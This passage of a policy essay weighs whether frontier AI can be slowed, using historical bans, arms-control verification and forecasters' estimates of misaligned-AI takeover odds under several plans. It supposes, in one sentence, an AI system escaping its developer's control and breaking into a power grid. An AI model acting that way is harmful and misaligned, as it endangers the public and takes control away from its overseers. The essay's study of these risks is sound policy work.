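Recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, led to the fastest binding rule of the six. In July 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments. Researchers seem to have complied until February 1975, when about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety precautions. The National Institutes of Health made these precautions conditions of its grants the following year, then relaxed them once the danger looked smaller. The moratorium and rules probably delayed some experiments by only a year or two, and the grant rules never bound private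 companies.

Nobody is known to have cloned a person, but Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, attributes this simply to low demand. Gene editing was more tempting, and in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He went to prison, and China later made such work a crime. Sandberg reviews many bans and says that none "have been watertight".

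### Why rivals rarely accept inspections

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a country can prove it isn't secretly arming by letting its rival inspect it, but the rival may also learn where to attack. Sometimes any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would also make the inspected country unsafe.

In their model, a country that faces only its rival's spies and satellites has no reason to cheat if

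[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k,

leaving out the discounting of future payoffs. Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the most the cheat could lose if the agreement ended, G is the gain from success, and k is the cost of trying.

Suppose an attempt costs 1 and has a 10% chance of gaining 30, while the agreement is worth 5. The rival then needs at least a one-in-three chance of detecting it. If its spies and satellites give it only a 20% chance, the countries need inspections. But inspections can reveal so much military information that the rival would do better to break the agreement and attack.

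Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in three periods:

- Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could easily see under construction. They didn't limit armies and air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how weak its defences were.
- In the Cold War, satellites made it possible to limit missiles in fixed silos without inspectors. For smaller mobile missiles, the superpowers needed inspections. They finally agreed in 1987, after American officials proposed a sensor that could identify banned missiles leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones.
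- After the Gulf War, Iraq blocked inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces even though it no longer had the weapons that inspectors were looking for. He feared that America would use the information to overthrow him, and the CIA had in fact infiltrated inspection teams.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) applies this reasoning to 24 military technologies. Agreements are hardest to reach when military and civilian versions look alike and the technology is used throughout the economy and the armed forces. Nuclear technology has only the first problem. A civilian enrichment plant can make bomb fuel, but inspecting it reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. AI has both problems, so Vaynman and Volpe place it in a "dead zone" and suggest regulating what countries do with AI rather than what they build.

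Their argument is strongest against a ban on military AI alone. A limit on every large training run wouldn't require inspectors to tell military models from civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the 1930s, when countries could have made cheating easier to spot by banning all motor vehicles. That would have meant giving up every civilian car and lorry, and a halt to frontier AI would also sacrifice civilian benefits. The proposed devices that check samples of a data centre's work resemble the 1987 missile sensor, because both are designed to reveal violations and little else.

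### Does frontier AI resemble the successes?

Restraint has worked best when a technology had few producers, visible inputs, cheap substitutes and little private gain. Frontier AI has the first two, at least for now. A handful of companies train the strongest models, and a few factories make nearly all the advanced chips. Barnett (2026) says in *The Closing Window* that most AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, which makes it easier to track.

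Better algorithms could erode this advantage. Barnett, who works at MIRI, cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year by a factor of between three, the figure mentioned earlier, and 60. If a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today, then at the slower rate a group with 16 chips could train an equally capable model in about eight years' time, with a training run of the same length. At the faster rate, the group could do this in about two years' time.

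A dangerous AI system would also be harder to give up than nuclear weapons once someone had built it. Inspectors can watch a country dismantle a warhead, but they can't be sure it has deleted every copy of a model. The largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Barnett therefore thinks governments should act before anyone trains such a model.

CFC producers could sell replacement chemicals, but frontier AI has only partial substitutes. Today's models can already do much of what customers want, and specialised systems could still help with drug discovery. But someone who wants a machine to do all the work of a top scientist has no safer product to buy.

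The biggest difference between these cases and AI is private gain. CFCs made up only about 2% of revenue at DuPont, the largest producer, so it could support a ban without risking the whole company. Frontier models are the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic. Hardly anyone wanted a cloned child, whereas companies and governments are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to get more powerful AI.

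### Can institutions act within 18 months?

The fastest of the six binding rules took twice as long as the 18-month takeoff in Gan's model. But this comparison is too harsh, because people have been warning about AI for years. In March 2023, thousands signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. It would be fairer to ask how quickly institutions act once an event makes a familiar danger urgent.

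| Event | What followed | Months until signature | Earlier preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| News in July 1962 that the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects | A US law requiring proof that new drugs work | 3 | Senate hearings since 1959 |
| Chernobyl accident, April 1986 | A treaty on early warning of nuclear accidents | 5 | International guidelines from 1985 |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | A ban on nuclear tests above ground | 10 | Talks since 1958 |
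| Discovery of the ozone hole, May 1985 | Montreal Protocol | 28 | Talks since the early 1980s |

Reform followed in all of these cases, so they show what is possible rather than what usually happens. In each, officials had done much of the work in advance. The two fastest treaties also required fairly little of the countries that signed them. Warning neighbours about an accident is a small burden, and the test ban let the superpowers continue testing underground. The thalidomide law was more demanding, but only one country had to agree to it.

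If a similar event happened at the start of an 18-month takeoff, a rule signed within ten months would come before the last three months, when most of the danger occurs in Gan's model. A rule that took 28 months would come too late, but it would be in time for the 36-month takeoff that Gan also considers. Signing a rule would not be enough. The Montreal Protocol came into force 15 months after it was signed, and an AI limit would also need trained inspectors and working equipment.

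The response to the incidents of summer 2026 has so far followed the same pattern, with the easier measures coming first. Anthropic began disclosing its incidents on 30 July, and OpenAI announced its first pause within three weeks. The White House Accord came two months after the disclosures, and that same month America and China agreed to set up their hotline. More than four months after the disclosures, no new federal law or treaty limits the speed of AI development.

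Legislation is usually slower. California's SB 53 took about a year from introduction to taking effect, and it followed a stronger bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025. Before the summer's incidents, Amodei wrote that Congress can take several years to act and worried that early AI policies were at least a year behind the technology. California's SB 27 would be unusually fast if its limits took effect as planned in April 2027, about eight months after the first disclosures.

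### Would a worse accident change that?

Accidents prompt reform mainly when the public can see what happened. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 children, and Congress unanimously passed a new drug law. The Sverdlovsk leak killed people, but Soviet secrecy prevented a clear international response. Companies publicly disclosed the AI incidents of 2026, but those incidents caused no comparable visible suffering.

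Most Americans already want AI development to slow down. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI is developing too fast, while 8% said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

Public support alone hasn't been enough. In a YouGov poll from July 2023, 72% of American voters preferred slowing AI down and 8% preferred speeding it up. The two polls asked different questions, so they don't show that support has fallen. But they suggest that most Americans wanted slower AI long before the 2026 incidents, and Congress still hasn't passed a law to limit how fast it is developed. Voters may worry about AI but still choose candidates based on other issues, such as prices or immigration.

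After the incidents, members of Congress at least had stronger bills to propose. If a worse accident happened, they could pass one of these, as their predecessors did with drug safety in 1962, instead of starting from nothing. The bills would be more useful if they set detailed limits on speed.

A frightening event can also start an arms race. The bombing of Hiroshima showed why nuclear weapons needed to be controlled, but Zaidi and Dafoe note that it also accelerated the Soviet bomb programme. If an AI system broke into a power grid, governments would likewise see both a danger and a weapon. They would be more likely to choose restraint if the AI had escaped its developer's control, because a weapon nobody can control is less attractive.

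### Two readings of the history

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, argues that people underestimate how often societies hold back from developing dangerous technologies, because the weapons that countries built are better remembered than the projects they abandoned. His examples of abandoned projects include nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons and a bomb hundreds of thousands of times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. He also notes that countries gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered.

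This is good evidence against the idea that people always build whatever gives them an advantage. It doesn't refute Bostrom's completion conjecture, because the conjecture sets no deadline. Many of the abandoned projects were also expensive, unreliable or less useful than the alternatives, so they were easy to give up. Maas accepts that AI lacks many of the features that made restraint possible with other technologies. For example, developers can sell weaker AI systems while they work on stronger ones, whereas a partly built atomic bomb has no value.

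Zaidi and Dafoe add that once a country can retaliate after any attack, more nuclear weapons make it little safer, while more capable AI may keep bringing advantages. But they think today's great powers have less sharply opposed interests and know more about each other than the superpowers did in 1946. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* finds that countries have reached arms control agreements even when relations were tense.

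None of these cases closely matches a general technology that is already making companies rich. Two of Sandberg's other examples are closer. In the 1990s, the US government tried to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad, but people could copy the software too easily. The European Union has restricted genetically modified crops, which are also profitable, more successfully, but farmers elsewhere kept growing them. Better AI algorithms could spread like encryption software. Large data centres are easier to control, but if only one region limits them, others could keep building, as farmers outside the EU kept growing the crops.

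## How far do forecasters expect policy to move the odds?

Frontier AI has no close historical precedent, so some people estimate a policy's effect directly. They compare the chance of a catastrophe if governments or companies adopted the policy with the chance if they didn't.

### Estimates for each plan

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports median estimates from *Comparing Possible Plans*, a supplement by Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2040*. The estimates assume that somebody attempts each plan from early 2029. The last column shows how likely Lifland and four co-authors think each plan is to happen.

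| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI capable of takeover | Chance of takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | 6 years | 28% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's AI projects and spend the longer lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 55% | 25% | 8–25% |
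| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 60% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 1 year | 75% | 10% | 25–50% |

Of these plans, only Plan A makes avoiding a takeover more likely than not, and none does the same for a great future. Even Plan A leaves a 30% chance of an outcome between takeover and a great future, which could include a dictatorship whose AI works as its owner intends. The ranking can also depend on the outcome being compared, since sabotaging China looks slightly better than domestic regulation for avoiding a takeover but ties with it on the chance of a great future.

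Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, though he is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. All five authors think the race is the most likely path.

The forecasters roughly agree on the risk of takeover under Plan A, which they put at between 19% and 30%. They disagree much more about the race, where Kokotajlo puts the risk at 90% and Greenblatt at 45%. By their estimates, Plan A would therefore lower the risk by at least 60 percentage points for Kokotajlo, but by at most 26 for Greenblatt.

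In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (October 2025), Greenblatt gave his own estimates of the probability and risk of each plan in a similar set. Multiplying the two gives each plan's contribution to the total risk.

| Greenblatt's plan | Chance that it happens | Takeover risk if it does | Percentage points added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: strong international agreement | 5% | 7% | 0.4 |
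| B: the US government secures time for safety work | 10% | 13% | 1.3 |
| C: the leading company spends its lead on safety | 25% | 20% | 5 |
| D: a small team inside the company gets limited compute | 45% | 45% | 20 |
| E: almost no dedicated effort | 15% | 75% | 11 |
| Total | 100% | | 38 |

If the chance of Plan A rose from 5% to 15% and the chance of Plan D fell by the same amount, the total risk would fall by less than four percentage points. Greenblatt concludes that people should mainly work on making Plans C and D go better.

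His 7% for Plan A is well below the lowest figure in the later supplement. Kokotajlo has since said in an interview that Plan A would leave roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which is also below the supplement's range. The definitions vary, but the same few people have given estimates from 7% to 30% for plans called Plan A.

The comparison may also be uneven because the authors worked out their own plan in far more detail than the others. Larsen, the lead author, writes for the AI Futures Project that nobody has published scenarios for rival plans in nearly as much detail. This could favour Plan A, because its authors have had time to fix its problems, or count against it, because they have found problems that nobody has yet looked for in the other plans.

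### Surveys and war games

A better-designed set of policy forecasts concerns pandemics. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters about human-caused epidemics, deliberate or accidental, that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%. This estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. It fell back to 0.4% if AI developers also protected their models against misuse and governments required companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

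These experts answered the same question with and without the safeguards, and they didn't all belong to one research group. But the safeguards they judged block known steps towards a weapon. Nobody can yet list the steps by which a misaligned superintelligence would escape control, so the effect of a treaty or a speed limit is much harder to estimate.

War games can show how people might react to a policy. In 2024, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues described 43 sessions of one such game, Intelligence Rising, in which players act as governments and AI companies as the technology advances. Players often reached international agreements and often had trouble keeping them. The paper draws on the facilitators' experience and did not test how different rules changed the outcome. An experiment could do that by starting many groups from the same position, giving half of them a working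 inspection system, and counting how often each half ended in disaster. The results would still partly reflect the designers' assumptions about how dangerous AI is.

The AI Futures Project says that tabletop exercises and conversations with company experts and policymakers also informed Plan A. The exercises may have exposed weak points in the plan, but a group can't derive a real-world probability from them.

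### One example behind several models

Gan's models use the AI Futures Project's example from August 2026, in which a government limit on risk cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. The Project thinks America could do this without letting China get ahead.

The example's 75% matches Lifland's figure for the race. Its 40% is lower than his 55% for domestic regulation, perhaps because the example assumes a well-run system while his estimate covers good and bad versions. The example assumes a 63% cut in cumulative hazard, compared with 42% in Lifland's estimate.

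The 1% monthly limit mentioned earlier would allow roughly the same 40% total risk if three companies each ran at that limit for 18 months. If the limit slowed the takeoff to 30 months, the total would reach about 60%. To keep the total from rising, a rule that gives developers more time must also hold them to a lower monthly risk.

Gan takes four inputs from the example: the 18 months, the three companies, the 75% risk from the race and the 40% risk with regulation. Because he assumes these numbers, his results can't confirm the example. He also tests a less dangerous world in which the race carries a 25% risk. He lowers the risk with regulation to 10% in that case, so that regulation still removes the same share of the hazard. This more optimistic case therefore also relies on the Project's view of how well regulation works.

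Using Lifland's 55% instead of 40% would change Gan's results considerably. By Gan's formula for a one-year pause, safety researchers would learn only about 55% as fast as he assumes, and a year of their work would remove about 44% of later hazard instead of 64%. His model of racing companies would also stop fitting, because above about 49%, no commercial prize, however strong, makes the companies settle on spending half their compute on capability research.

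The other estimates overlap as well. Lifland wrote the plan comparison and helped write the August example, while Greenblatt worked on *AI 2040* after publishing his own list. People who talk to each other tend to make the same mistakes, so averaging their answers removes less error than averaging independent ones. If the errors of n forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, and each forecaster is equally accurate alone, their average is worth about

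n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent forecasts. With five people and a correlation of 0.8, which is only an illustration, that comes to 1.2.

### From a good policy to lower risk

A policy's effect on the overall risk depends on whether anyone adopts it and whether it lasts, as well as on how well it works. Suppose that the risk is 75% without an international deal, and that:

- The chance that countries adopt the deal is 10%.
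- If they do, the chance that it holds long enough is 60%.
- If it holds, the risk is 20%.
- If it collapses, the risk is 85%, because countries restart the race with more chips and more developers near the frontier.

The risk once countries have signed the deal is

0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 85% = 46%.

The overall risk, before anyone knows whether they will sign, is

0.1 × 46% + 0.9 × 75% = 72%.

Signing the deal would lower the risk by 29 points and make a safe outcome more likely than not. But the possibility of a deal lowers the overall risk by only about three points, because countries probably won't sign it. With the other figures unchanged, the chance of their signing would have to exceed 86% to bring the overall risk below 50%.

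In this example, the deal is worth attempting if it has more than a 15% chance of holding. The threshold is higher for someone less worried about AI. If they put the risk at 25% without a deal, 5% with a deal that held and 35% after a deal collapsed, the deal would need at least a 33% chance of holding to avoid increasing the risk.

Lifland's 28% for Plan A covers all attempts at the plan, so it should already include some that collapse. If the risk is 20% when the deal holds and 85% when it collapses, as in the example, his figure would mean that the deal holds about 88% of the time. That may be too hopeful. Hamamoto reports that Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2040*, worries most that the deal will move too slowly and fall apart. American and Russian limits on nuclear weapons lasted for decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

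If a deal is unlikely, it matters what people give up to pursue one. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) objects to the idea that careful companies must stop and raise awareness whatever their rivals do. He wants people to work for a global pause but keep a fallback in which careful companies stay ahead, pause together near the end, and use their lead for alignment research.

By Lifland's figures, stopping alone would have to raise the chance of Plan A by roughly five percentage points to make up for giving up a company-led slowdown. This assumes that the slowdown has a 15% chance of happening and that without it there would be a race. Giving it up would then raise the overall risk by about 2.3 points, while each point moved from the chance of a race to the chance of Plan A would lower the risk by about 0.5 points. By Greenblatt's figures, stopping alone would have to raise the chance of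 Plan A by 16 points.

This calculation assumes that the careful companies would slow down near the end, and that they would have a lead they could give up. *AI 2027*, the Project's earlier scenario, forecast gaps of three to nine months between the leading companies. When the Project checked its predictions in February 2026, the gaps were about zero to two months. Companies that are nearly level could still pause together, but a company pausing alone would have very little time before its rivals caught up.

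### Why the conditional figures can mislead

Risk may differ between worlds that adopt a policy and worlds that don't for reasons other than the policy itself. For example, a government willing to sign a strict treaty might have supervised its companies well even without one.

Suppose that one world in five has careful governments. In those worlds, a race carries a 50% risk and a treaty lowers it to 30%. The other worlds have careless governments that never sign a treaty, and the risk there is 80%. If half of the careful worlds sign, a forecaster would correctly give a 30% risk with a treaty and about 77% without one. The difference is 47 points, but the treaty itself lowers the risk by only 20 points in the careful worlds.

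The bias can also make a treaty look less useful than it is. If countries sign one only after a frightening accident, the worlds with treaties will tend to be the ones where alignment is hard. Those worlds might remain dangerous even if the treaty helped a great deal.

Greenblatt's plans differ in how much governments and companies care about the problem, so the fall from 45% in Plan D to 7% in Plan A partly reflects their greater concern and can't be credited to the agreement alone. Forecasters could better isolate a treaty's effect by imagining that the US Senate approves or rejects it by one vote and estimating the risk in each case, since the two cases would otherwise be almost the same.

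### When alignment is harder or time is shorter

Greenblatt and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, disagree about how much a few months of safety work would achieve. Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover at about 20% if the leading company slowed down by itself, and his 2025 figures imply that an international agreement would lower it by another 13 points. Kokotajlo puts the same risk at roughly 70%, so an agreement would lower it by at least 40 points even on the most pessimistic figure that any of the co-authors gives for Plan A. Forecasters who think alignment is harder expect a long international slowdown to add more to what companies could do alone.

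If alignment is close to impossible, an indefinite halt looks better than Plan A, which eventually lets developers build superintelligence. The Project gives no figures for a halt in its comparison. It thinks a halt might be better than Plan A, but doubts that a halt would last and expects it to produce less progress on alignment.

If alignment is easy, a long slowdown prevents fewer disasters and delays the benefits. Whether to slow down then depends more on misuse, war and who controls the AI. A careful developer's lead could give society time to build defences before careless developers caught up.

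The time left matters as well. With 20 years, legislators could pass a modest law, see where it failed and strengthen it, which might be enough even if alignment were fairly hard. With two years, they would have little time to correct mistakes. If alignment also proved very hard, it would hardly matter which country built superintelligence first, and an emergency halt would be the strongest option.

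An international pause would be more disruptive without preparation. The AI Futures Project thinks each country might then have to shut down most of its AI chips for a while. With preparation, inspectors could leave the chips running and check that companies used them only to serve customers.

Lifland's comparison assumes that each plan begins in early 2029. In September 2026, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that there was about a 50% chance that AI would automate the whole AI research process by the end of 2028. If he is right, the 28% risk estimate for Plan A is for a deal that has about an even chance of starting after the most dangerous period has begun.
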